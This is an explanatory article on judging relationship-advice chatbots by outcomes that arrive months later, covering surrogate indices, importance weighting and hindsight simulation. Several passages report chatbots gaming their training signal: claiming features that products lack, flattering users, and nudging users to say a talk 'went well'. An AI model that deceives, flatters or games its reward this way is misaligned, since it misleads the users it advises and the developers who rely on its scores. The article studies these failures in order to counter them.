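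Another approach is to predict the final result after every message and credit each message with the change in the prediction. *TRACE* (2026) traces this idea to Richard Sutton's 1988 work on *temporal-difference learning*. If the predicted chance of a good outcome in June rises from 50% to 55% after the twelfth message, that message gets five points. This works only if the predictions are good, and the main new evidence after each message is the user's reply. If the prediction rises just because the user sounds calmer, soothing messages would get credit even when the relationship hasn't improved.

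Some methods for training chatbots on emotional conversations directly reward them for the user's reaction. *EIBench* (2026) trains a chatbot on simulated users, rewarding it at the end of the conversation and also for each reply that makes the user less upset or more willing to engage. The per-reply rewards help show which replies had which effects. But rewarding a chatbot for calming the user in the next message is very close to rewarding immediate satisfaction. A developer who adopted this method to help a chatbot learn from outcomes months later could end up training it for immediate satisfaction again, which using later outcomes was supposed to prevent.

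### Using partial results at Spotify

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each user, have made more progress with delayed feedback. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to for two months. If it waits two months to judge a new show, it learns nothing about the show while it is new. If it judges by first clicks instead, it promotes shows that people try only once.

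*Impatient Bandits* (Kelly Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses each day's listening data as it comes in. Its model learns from complete 60-day records of older shows how early listening relates to later listening. When a new show has been out for ten days, the model combines those ten days of data with the older pattern to predict the 60-day total and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It updates both every day.

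In simulations based on Spotify data, the researchers compared this method, which uses partial results, with one that waited the full 60 days and one that used only whether listeners came back the day after discovering a show. The next-day measure was a poor guide, and the program that relied on it kept making bad choices. The method using partial results did almost as well as a hypothetical program given all 60 days of results immediately.

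Spotify then tested the method for two months on a shelf of recommended podcasts, with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's system was also designed to increase 60-day listening but had to wait for complete records. The table shows how much better or worse the new method did per recommendation displayed.

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users who tried the show | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
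| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Across all shows, the method led to slightly fewer first listens but more lasting ones. A developer who judged it by clicks would have rejected it. Spotify later extended it to podcast recommendations for hundreds of millions of listeners.

A chatbot developer could try something similar with short monthly check-ins, but would lack two of Spotify's advantages. First, Spotify had thousands of complete histories to learn from. When the researchers ran a simulation without the knowledge gained from those histories, the method did about as badly as waiting for the full results. No developer has published comparable histories of couples after AI advice. Second, Spotify's early results are part of the final one, because the 60-day total includes the first ten days.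 How a couple feels in February is not part of how they feel in June, so the developer would have to test whether an early measure can substitute for a later one.

### When the outcome outlives the model

A chatbot developer may have replaced its model several times before a six-month outcome arrives, whereas a podcast stays the same over 60 days. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the launch dates of its Opus models.

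| Model | Launch in 2026 | Six-month outcome of advice given on launch day | Newer Opus models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | August 5 | 4.7, 4.8, 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | October 16 | 4.8, 5, 5.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | November 28 | 5, 5.5 |

Anthropic launched a new Opus model every 57 days on average between February and September. According to its *Model deprecations*, Opus 4.6 will stay available until at least February 2027, and the company has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model writes. But the company wants to improve the next model, and the outcomes from August relate to answers that Opus 4.6 wrote in February.

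The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which counts an old result more heavily if the new model would be more likely to give the same answer. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives the general formula, which for this case is

average result of the new model = average over old answers of (new probability / old probability) × result

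Suppose the old model gave a verdict in 80 of 100 quarrels and asked questions in the other 20. Of the users, 40% did well after a verdict and 60% did well after questions, for a total of 44 in 100. The new model gives a verdict 20% of the time and asks questions 80% of the time. Each old verdict gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each old set of questions gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The 32 good results after verdicts count as 8 and the 12 after questions count as 48, so the estimate for the new model is 56 in 100. This estimate is correct if both kinds of answer still work as well as they did.

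The estimate now depends heavily on 20 conversations. Researchers measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which *PipelineRL* (2025) describes as the number of fresh samples that the reweighted old ones are worth. A common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 100²/325, so the 100 old conversations are worth about 31 new ones.

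The calculation becomes unreliable when the developer applies it to the exact text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences at each token compound. If the new model is 2% more likely to write each token of a 300-token answer, the weight is 1.02^300, or about 380. If it is 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.002. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the text.

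Suppose the ratio between the two models' probabilities varies independently from token to token, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size then shrinks by a factor of 1.01 with every token, so a thousand answers of 300 tokens each are worth about 50 fresh ones. Over a conversation of forty such messages, or 12,000 tokens, the factor has 52 digits, so all the conversations ever held with a chatbot would be worth less than one fresh conversation.

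Developers can keep the weights under control in several ways, each of which introduces a different error. They can cap the largest weights, which *EPIC* (2026) describes as accepting some bias in exchange for more stable training. They can also weight each token separately, but *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects the model's answers at each point in a stored conversation, not the conversation that led there. If the new model had asked in its third message who cancelled the weekends, the user would have replied differently, and the other thirty-seven messages would never have followed. The error grows with the total difference between the two models over the conversation. It may be tolerable when the old data come from slightly earlier in the same training run, but models three releases apart differ much more.

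A more practical option is to ignore the exact wording and sort answers into a few broad types, as in the example with verdicts and questions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this with a health-coaching chatbot, comparing simple rules such as always or never using an external tool. The estimates were still imprecise. Always using the tool scored 0.30 on the study's combined measure (plausible range almost zero to 0.52), while never using it scored 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20).

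Broad types also hide improvements within a type. If the new model asks better questions than the old one did, reweighting old results can't reveal it. Reweighting also can't evaluate a recommendation to see a counsellor if the old model never made one, because there are no results to reweight. A reward model trained on the old outcomes could still score the recommendation, but the score would be a guess based on how users fared after other kinds of advice.

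## Early measures that could stand in for late ones

A developer could avoid most of the wait if something measured within days showed how users would be doing after six months. Medical researchers already use such measures in cancer trials, where they often track tumour size because survival takes years to observe. An early measure used in place of a late outcome is called a *surrogate*. A chatbot developer might ask users after two weeks whether they had talked to their partner, and judge the advice by their answers.

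An early measure can predict the later outcome and still be a poor surrogate. Users who feel hopeful on the first evening may be happier months later because their relationships were better to begin with. To use hopefulness as a surrogate, the developer needs to know whether a version of the chatbot that makes more users hopeful also leaves more of them better off.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict requirement. The surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the true outcome. Among people with the same early result, knowing which treatment they had must not help to predict how they end up. In symbols,

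W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the version of the advice, Y is the outcome at six months, S is the early measure and X is what the researcher knew about the user beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose S records whether the user talked to their partner within two weeks. The criterion holds if users who talked after answer A do as well in spring as similar users who talked after answer B, and the same is true of users who didn't talk. It fails if answer A also convinces users that their partner doesn't respect them, and this belief harms the relationship whether or not they talk.

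According to *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, a treatment that changes the outcome will also change a surrogate that meets the criterion, but a treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome. For example, Answer B might lead to more good talks and more bad ones, with no overall effect on the outcome. The developer therefore has to estimate how much each early result matters for the later outcome.

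### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this by combining several early measures into one prediction. Applied to the quarrel, the method has four steps:

1. Find people whose early measures and later outcomes are both on record. The researcher does not need to know what advice they received.
2. Use their records to estimate h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the average later outcome of people with early results S and background X.
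3. Randomly assign new users to answer A or B and collect their early results.
4. Calculate h for each new user and subtract the average for A from the average for B.

The outcome in the invented example below is users' well-being on a 100-point scale, which can be measured whether or not the couple stays together. For simplicity, the example ignores background.

| Within two weeks | Average well-being of earlier users at six months | Users per 100 after A | Users per 100 after B |
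|---|---|---|---|
| A talk that went well | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| A talk that went badly | 52 | 10 | 20 |
| No talk | 58 | 70 | 40 |

The average of h is 59.8 after A and 61.6 after B, so the index predicts that B will leave users 1.8 points better off. If B had instead led to 30 good talks and 35 bad ones, its average would have been 59.5, slightly lower than after A, even though more than twice as many users would have talked to their partner.

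The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The first is *unconfoundedness*: users who get A and users who get B do not differ in other ways that matter, which random assignment ensures on average. The second is *surrogacy*, which is Prentice's criterion. The third is *comparability*: an early result predicts the same late result for new users as for the earlier ones. If the earlier users were all in couples therapy, for example, a good talk may have helped them more than it would help someone whose only adviser is a chatbot.

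Athey and colleagues also derive the size of the error when surrogacy fails. Without background variables, it is

error = average of [D(S) × ρ(S) × (1 − ρ(S))] / [ρ × (1 − ρ)]

D(S) is the difference in later outcomes between B users and A users with the same early result. ρ(S) is the share of users with that result who got B, and ρ is the share of all users who got B. In the example, the two groups are the same size, and if D is the same for everyone, the error is about 0.91 times D. If B lowered well-being by two points in a way the early measures missed, the whole predicted gain would disappear.

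### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a randomised trial of 5,445 people had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers estimated the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, then used it to predict the Riverside result from early data alone. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

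| Early data used | Predicted by the index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 1 year | 4.7 points | 11.0 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

The simpler method's predictions were far too high for years, because the programme's large initial effect later faded. The index was almost exactly right with 18 months of records, but with only three months it missed most of the effect, because the programme was still helping people in ways those records did not show.

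This success depended heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same 18 months of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. A statistical test also rejected comparability, though the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. The researchers could run these checks because they already had nine years of outcomes. Their early measures included employment, which was also part of the outcome, just as early listening was part of the outcome at Spotify.

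*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows why the weighting matters in a business setting. Estimates from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. But a policy designed to raise revenue directly in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

Athey and colleagues recommend building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Searches have found no such index for relationship advice.

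### The surrogate paradox

Doctors once used irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for death from heart disease. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and a drug that suppressed the irregularities won approval. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later trials found the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. A National Academies timeline lists the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1989, as the first example of a treatment that improved a surrogate but made patients' outcomes worse.

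Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A stronger correlation between the two is not enough to prevent this. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when improving the surrogate does improve the outcome on average.

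Flattery could produce the paradox in relationship advice. Suppose a developer asks users whether they feel understood. Earlier users who said yes averaged 65 points for well-being six months later, and those who said no averaged 55, mostly because people who feel understood tend to have supportive partners and friends. A flattering version of the chatbot then raises the share who say yes from 40% to 70%, so the index predicts an average gain of 0.3 × 10, or three points. But feeling understood by a chatbot may not bring the benefits of a supportive partner. If it brings none, and the flattery also makes users slower to apologise, their well-being might instead fall by an average of two points.

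Ibrahim and colleagues found part of this pattern in their experiments. People said they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77). Yet users felt more emotionally supported by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one (d = 0.54), with no detectable difference in practical information. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it but were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. A developer choosing between the two versions by how understood users felt would have picked the one with the worse social result. The trial does not establish the paradox for relationships, though, because nobody measured how the users' relationships were going months later.

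The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists for medical researchers. They apply to advice as well:

- **Could the advice do harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate?** An answer might encourage a talk but also persuade the user that their partner is a narcissist.
- **Could something else explain why the surrogate goes with good outcomes?** An approachable partner makes both a good talk and a happy spring more likely.
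- **Could the advice change the surrogate for the wrong people?** It might lead to extra talks only among couples who already talk constantly, when talking would help only those who avoid the subject.

Random assignment does not remove the problem in the second question, because answer B may get more users with difficult partners to talk. Users who talked after B would then have worse prospects than users who talked after A. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden causes, such as how difficult a partner is, can break surrogacy even if the treatment works entirely through the early measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for such cases.

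A good average can also hide harm to some users. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work on the individual surrogate paradox that calculates bounds on how many people could be harmed while their early measure looks good. For example, a user with a violent partner might report fewer quarrels after two weeks because they have stopped objecting to anything.

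### Candidates from the user's own reports

The earliest candidate is the user's intention to act on the advice. In the large British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that intention stated right after the chat predicted whether people reported following the advice two to three weeks later. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Intention is a useful early sign of influence, but a chatbot can influence people to act unwisely. The sycophantic chatbot also produced stronger intentions than the neutral one, so a developer who used intention as a surrogate would again have favoured the sycophantic chatbot.

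Asking users after two weeks what they did is better than asking what they plan to do, because some people never carry out their plans. In the same trial, well-being improved more among people who had followed the advice than among those who had not, by 0.11 points for those who discussed a problem and 0.17 for those who discussed a hobby. Since the hobby group gained as well, these figures would be a poor basis for an index.

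In the trial, people randomly assigned to discuss a problem instead of a hobby were 16 percentage points more likely to follow advice, but their well-being at follow-up was not detectably different. However, even if following advice improved well-being by 0.11 to 0.17 points, 16 more people in every 100 following it would raise the average by only 0.02 to 0.03. The trial was too imprecise to rule out an increase that small, so it neither supports nor refutes counting followed advice as a success.

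Recording what kind of action the user took would be more useful than recording only whether they followed the advice. An apology, a threat and a move to a friend's flat all count as following advice, and an index could give each a different value. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more, which is another reason to be cautious about treating compliance as a sign of good advice.

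*Perspective-taking*, the ability to see a conflict from the other person's side, seems a natural early measure for advice based on a one-sided account, but the only direct evidence from the trials of AI advice is discouraging. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no worse at perspective-taking than users of the neutral one. A test at that point could therefore have passed the chatbot that did worse on social satisfaction over three weeks.

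An attempt at repair, such as an apology or an offer to talk, is probably the most promising early measure for ordinary quarrels. If both partners joined the study, the other partner could confirm that the attempt happened. But Cheng and colleagues measured only willingness to make amends, and searches found no study that counts real attempts after AI advice and then checks on the relationship months later. An attempt is also not always a good sign, since a frightened partner may apologise constantly.

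### Early change in satisfaction

A developer could also use an early reading of the outcome itself, such as the change in relationship satisfaction after two weeks. Online platforms often do something similar. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better stand-in for a long-term measure than its short-term version. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

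The experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time, but one exception they named was a change to the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Flattery may resemble clickbait, because it is attractive immediately and any harm comes later.

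The evidence from couples is mixed. In Christensen's trial, the therapy with better results early in treatment had worse results two years after treatment ended. In the breakup trial, the chatbot stayed ahead at both follow-ups, but its lead shrank by more than half. Early change may therefore be a fair guide to which version is better, but a poor guide to the size of the difference. The developer would also need a second measure, such as well-being, for users who separate within the two weeks.

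### Predicting recovery from the sound of a conversation

An early measure could also come from recordings of couples talking, rather than from self-reports. Nasir and colleagues tried to use the sound of couples' voices to predict how they had fared in Christensen's trial. They used the trial's recordings of ten-minute discussions held before therapy, at 26 weeks and at two years. Software separated the husband's speech from the wife's and measured features such as pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the voice. It also measured how these features changed from one speaker's turn to the next, and between the recording before therapy and a later one.

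The researchers had about 140 outcomes from 88 couples. They trained a program on most of the couples and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested it on every couple. For comparison, they trained the same kind of program on ratings by human observers, who had watched the videos and scored 33 kinds of behaviour, such as blame and affection.

| Information used | Recovered or not | Which of four outcomes |
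|---|---|---|
| None, always guessing the most common result | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Observers' ratings | 75.6% | 61.8% |
| Sound | 79.3% | 64.1% |
| Sound and ratings | 79.6% | 64.1% |

In about four cases out of five, the program could tell from sound alone whether a couple had recovered, slightly more often than it could from the observers' ratings. Greater variation in loudness correlated with recovery at about 0.30. But the researchers started with more than 10,000 sound measurements for about 140 outcomes, so the program could easily have picked up patterns that would not hold in another group of couples.

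The program also used a recording made at two years to judge whether a couple had recovered by then, so its results aren't forecasts. The study did not test how well the 26-week recording predicts the two-year result, which is what a developer would want to know. Even if it predicted that result accurately, the sound of a conversation would not be a good surrogate, because teaching couples to vary their loudness would be unlikely to save their relationship. Most chatbot developers also would not have recordings of both partners.

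### Experts' guesses about long-term benefit

The developer can also skip follow-up and ask experienced people which answer would help more in the long run. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues did this in *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), using 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each request was paired with the top-rated human reply, another highly rated human reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters, who included teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, ranked the four replies for overall effectiveness and, separately, for long-term benefit, without knowing which came from an AI.

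Replies from both AI models ranked above the human replies, and the gap was wider for long-term benefit. In a second study, where an AI model revised some of the replies, the revised human replies did best overall, but the revised GPT-4o replies did best on long-term benefit. Asking about long-term benefit can therefore change which reply raters prefer, so a developer who wants them to consider it should ask about it directly.

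But nobody checked whether the raters were right. They read the same text as any other rater and did not learn what happened to the person who had asked. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that they may not technically be. Self-discipline is also a different problem from a quarrel with a partner who has their own view. The raters preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on most qualities, although they found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. If raters like a warm, well-organised answer, they may assume that it will also do more good. Their guesses would be much more useful if a researcher collected them during a randomised trial and compared them with the results six months later.

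### Why training can break a surrogate

A surrogate that works well for comparing two existing versions can fail once a developer trains a model to raise it. Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*. The index comes from records in which nobody was trying to change the early measure. Training then reinforces whatever raises that measure, even if it does nothing for the outcome.

In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, a company estimates its index from informative advertisements, where clicks are correlated with purchases because people click when they want the product. The index then overestimates sales from a clickbait advertisement, which gets clicks from people who don't want the product. In an example from the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, a platform finds that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. It then sends everyone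 a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without making people like the service any better.

The same could happen with the talks in the earlier example. Suppose a developer trains the version that gives answer B to produce more reports of talks that went well, and such reports rise from 40 to 60 per 100 users. Reports of bad talks stay at 20, and reports of no talk fall to 20. The index rises from 61.6 to 64.0. But the chatbot may have learned to suggest a brief, harmless chat about the weekends and then ask the user, "That went well, didn't it?" If the extra 20 talks do no more good than having no talk, average well-being stays at 61.6 and the rise in the index reflects no real improvement.

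Using several early measures makes this harder. In the advertising example, the company could also record how long people stay on the website, since clickbait raises clicks more easily than it raises interest. A developer could combine the user's report of a talk with the partner's report, a question about fear and a satisfaction score. But a model optimized hard enough may still find a way to raise all of them, and the more complicated the index, the harder it is to see why it rose. For that reason, the experts at the workshop generally preferred simple surrogates.

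### How often to check against real outcomes

Sigerson and colleagues give no fixed interval for rechecking a surrogate. The experts agreed that an index works well only for experiments similar to those it came from, that it can go out of date as the experiments change, and that validating it requires at least some long experiments. For a chatbot, this suggests rechecking the index for every version that the developer has trained on it, and whenever the users or the type of advice change substantially.

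The checks would have to overlap, because at the pace of Anthropic's Opus launches in 2026, about three newer models would be out before a six-month check of the first was complete. For each new version, the developer could randomly assign a small group of willing users to it and a second group to its predecessor, keep both groups on their versions for six months, and compare the real difference with the predicted one. Detecting a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 replies per group, or nearly 19,000 replies a year for six new versions. A large company could collect that many replies, but these checks would not detect the much smaller average effects that most changes probably have.

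Until the late results arrive, the developer should trust the index less than its standard error suggests. In the job-training test, the 18-month prediction had half the standard error of the actual nine-year result, but a standard error does not include the risk that the surrogacy or comparability assumption is wrong. That risk is greatest when a new version changes the early measures more than any earlier version did, because no past outcomes show how such a large change affects late results.

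Platforms also tend to stop experiments early when the results look very bad, so they have more long-term data on changes that seemed to work than on changes that seemed harmful. A chatbot developer should stop giving advice that appears dangerous, but it can still follow up with the people who received it. Without that follow-up, the developer will know least about how well its surrogate detects harm.

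## Rating advice after a simulated outcome

A developer unwilling to wait even two weeks for an early measure could simulate what happens next. In *hindsight simulation*, a language model writes a plausible consequence of the advice, and the evaluator reads it before rating the advice. The user who quarrelled over the weekends would rate answer A or B in November, after reading an invented account of the spring. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots this way to advise shoppers, diners and students.

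### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the total benefit to the user after the conversation ends:

U = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … + γ^N·r_N

Here r_t is how well things go for the user in period t, by the user's own values, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. A rating given when the chat ends relies on a forecast of U, which can come from the user or from a *world model*, a program that simulates consequences:

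foresight value = average of U over the states of the world s that the user believes in, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U over the states of the world s that the world model considers likely, P(s | w)

The state s might be whether a television really has a certain feature, or whether a partner still cares. The user's state of mind after the chat is z, and w is the information the developer gives the world model. In both cases the user acts on z, so the advice can still change what they do. The chatbot's answer also shapes the user's beliefs b, but it can't affect P if the developer leaves it out of w.

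A chatbot trained on foresight value can raise its score by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic, and making a false claim is often easier than improving the advice. Training on hindsight value removes the reward for merely making the user optimistic.

### Training a shop assistant

In the shopping experiment, a simulated customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't. The training loop goes like this:

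1. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the three televisions or nothing.
3. The world model reveals whether the chosen television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer says which shop gave the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on a large number of these choices.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out step 3. Liang and colleagues ran both versions with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the consequences.

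A score called true utility measured the real result. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbots had learned to claim features the products didn't have. The same happened with restaurants and online courses.

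Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a requirement, chose questions for the chatbot from a short menu, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

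| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the later ones by about 0.8. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the truthful chatbot.

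Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and learned only whether it had one feature they needed. People will naturally lower their rating when they learn that a chatbot lied about that feature. The experiment is good evidence that ratings made in hindsight can be used to train a chatbot to state checkable facts correctly, but it doesn't test advice whose effects are gradual or open to dispute.

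The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On tests for invented facts, the hindsight-trained model averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.44 before any. Its tendency to change answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, fell only slightly, from 0.685 before training to 0.667. This result is less encouraging for relationship advice, where the main worry is that the model will just agree with the user.

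### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

A simulator that makes many mistakes can still remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. In the invented example below, the partner who cancelled the weekends has either lost interest or taken on too much work. The table gives the user's well-being in spring on a 100-point scale.

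| What the user does | Partner has lost interest | Partner is overworked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, as A encourages | 70 | 40 |
| Talks to the partner first, as B suggests | 50 | 75 |

The two explanations are equally likely. Answer A makes the user 90% sure that the partner has lost interest, so the user expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40, or 67 points, from leaving. Answer B leaves the user undecided and expecting 62.5 points from a talk, so A gets the higher immediate rating. Training would push the chatbot to sound surer, since every ten percentage points of certainty adds three points to what the user expects from leaving.

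A simulator that gives each explanation a 50% chance scores A at 55 and B at 62.5, however persuasive A was. If it wrongly puts the chance of lost interest at 60%, B still scores higher, 60 to 58. A scores higher only if the simulator puts that chance above about 64%.

At 80%, A would lead 64 to 55, and training would teach the chatbot to encourage people to leave partners who are merely overworked. Training would no longer reward exaggeration directly, but it could still reward exaggeration that gets users to do what the simulator overrates.

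Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B simulate the consequences of its own advice. In one version of the training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model did the simulating and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The small model made more mistakes, but its simulations still provided most of the benefit.

They also compared the simulated customer with people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, the larger model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The check covered how the model chose and rated, but not whether it could predict a consequence that nobody had written down in advance.

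### Inventing the partner

Searches turn up no published test of hindsight simulation on relationship advice. The table shows what each step would involve.

| Step | Television | Quarrel over the weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The chatbot says which televisions have 8K resolution | The chatbot gives answer A or B |
| Decision | The customer buys one | The user leaves or suggests a talk |
| Consequence | The television has 8K resolution or it doesn't | An invented partner reacts, and the couple lives through an invented winter |
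| Rating | The customer compares two shops | The user compares the results of A and B |
| Training | True claims about features become more likely | Answers that work on the invented partner become more likely |

In the shop, the developer already has a list of features that determines whether the customer chose well, but there is no such list for the partner. The simulator has to guess from an angry user's description whether the partner has lost interest or is overworked, and its guess may change with the user's mood.

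*Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 604 invented episodes in which someone behaved ambiguously. About 30% of the models' explanations were negative when the narrator said nothing about their mental health, and about 39% were negative when the narrator described symptoms of depression. The models became more certain when the narrator kept asking, although they had learned nothing new about the episode. An AI model graded the explanations, and the narrators were scripted, so the figures may not hold for real users.

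*ASIDE* (2026), which presents a tool for couples in conflict, cites 25 experiments on how accurately people judge another person's view. Participants became more accurate when they asked the person for their view, but not when they were told to imagine it.

The developer also has to keep the chatbot's influence out of the simulator. The full conversation may include descriptions of the partner that the user picked up from the chatbot, such as "cold" or "controlling." Showing the simulator only the user's first message, written before any advice, would avoid this, but it would leave out important facts that users often mention later, such as that the partner controls their money. A simulator without those facts could reward dangerous advice.

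Even this precaution fails when the chatbot writes a message for the user to send. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about it, but a simulated partner's response depends on how the message is worded, and so do the simulator's mistakes. If simulated partners forgive anything that begins with "I've been reflecting on us", the chatbot will learn to use that phrase in everyone's messages, including those to partners who can't stand it.

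The shopping experiments revealed another weakness. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. Checking that purchase alone would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, but not that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues call this kind of check *partial hindsight*. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, which reveals the full information.

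In real life, a user who leaves sees how leaving went but never how talking to their partner would have gone. A simulator can show both, which no follow-up survey can do. But the comparison is only as reliable as the invented partner in both versions, and a vivid account of the conversation could make a sensible decision to leave look like a mistake.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that events after period N can change the difference in total benefit between two courses of action by at most

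γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

With monthly periods and γ at 0.9, a simulation that runs to month 6 leaves out up to 48% of the largest possible difference, compared with about 7% for one that runs to month 24. The mother in the earlier example, who left a partner who shoved her, might look worse off after a month and better off after two years, so a short simulation would penalise the advice that helped her. A longer simulation contains more invented events, and the limit in the formula doesn't measure how realistic those events are.

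### Forecasting real couples

*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated couples with real ones. The researchers used surveys of both partners to write a description of each person. Two copies of a language model then played the partners at a series of turning points, such as a relocation or a quarrel and reconciliation. At each one, a coordinating program offered three or four actions. The researchers ran five simulations per couple and used them to predict whether the couple would still be together two years later.

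The predictions were right for 65 of 101 couples (64%), while a model given only the descriptions was right for 49 (49%). Acting out the turning points seems to have improved the predictions, but the researchers tested the result against a coin toss, which is an easy standard if most couples had the same outcome. If 70% stayed together, always guessing "together" would have beaten the simulation. The simulation also used both partners' descriptions of themselves and each other, whereas a chatbot usually has only one person's account.

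*Love First, Know Later* (2025) takes a similar approach to matching people who might date. It simulates only critical moments because simulating years of interaction would take too much computation. It assumes that a few such moments decide how a relationship turns out, which may be less true of couples who drift apart without a serious quarrel.

Research using ordinary questionnaires suggests that forecasting how a relationship will turn out is hard. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (2020), Joel, Eastwick and colleagues combined data from 43 studies that followed 11,196 couples for 14 months on average. People's initial reports about their relationship explained up to 45% of the differences in relationship quality at the start, but at most 18% at the end of each study. Nothing the partners reported did much to predict whether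 their relationship would get better or worse.

In the same study, people's own answers predicted their satisfaction two to four times as well as their partner's answers did, and the partner's answers did not improve the prediction once the researchers had the person's own view of the relationship. A simulator given only the user's account may therefore forecast the user's general satisfaction almost as well as one given both partners' accounts. To forecast how the partner will take a particular message, it would still need information about the partner.

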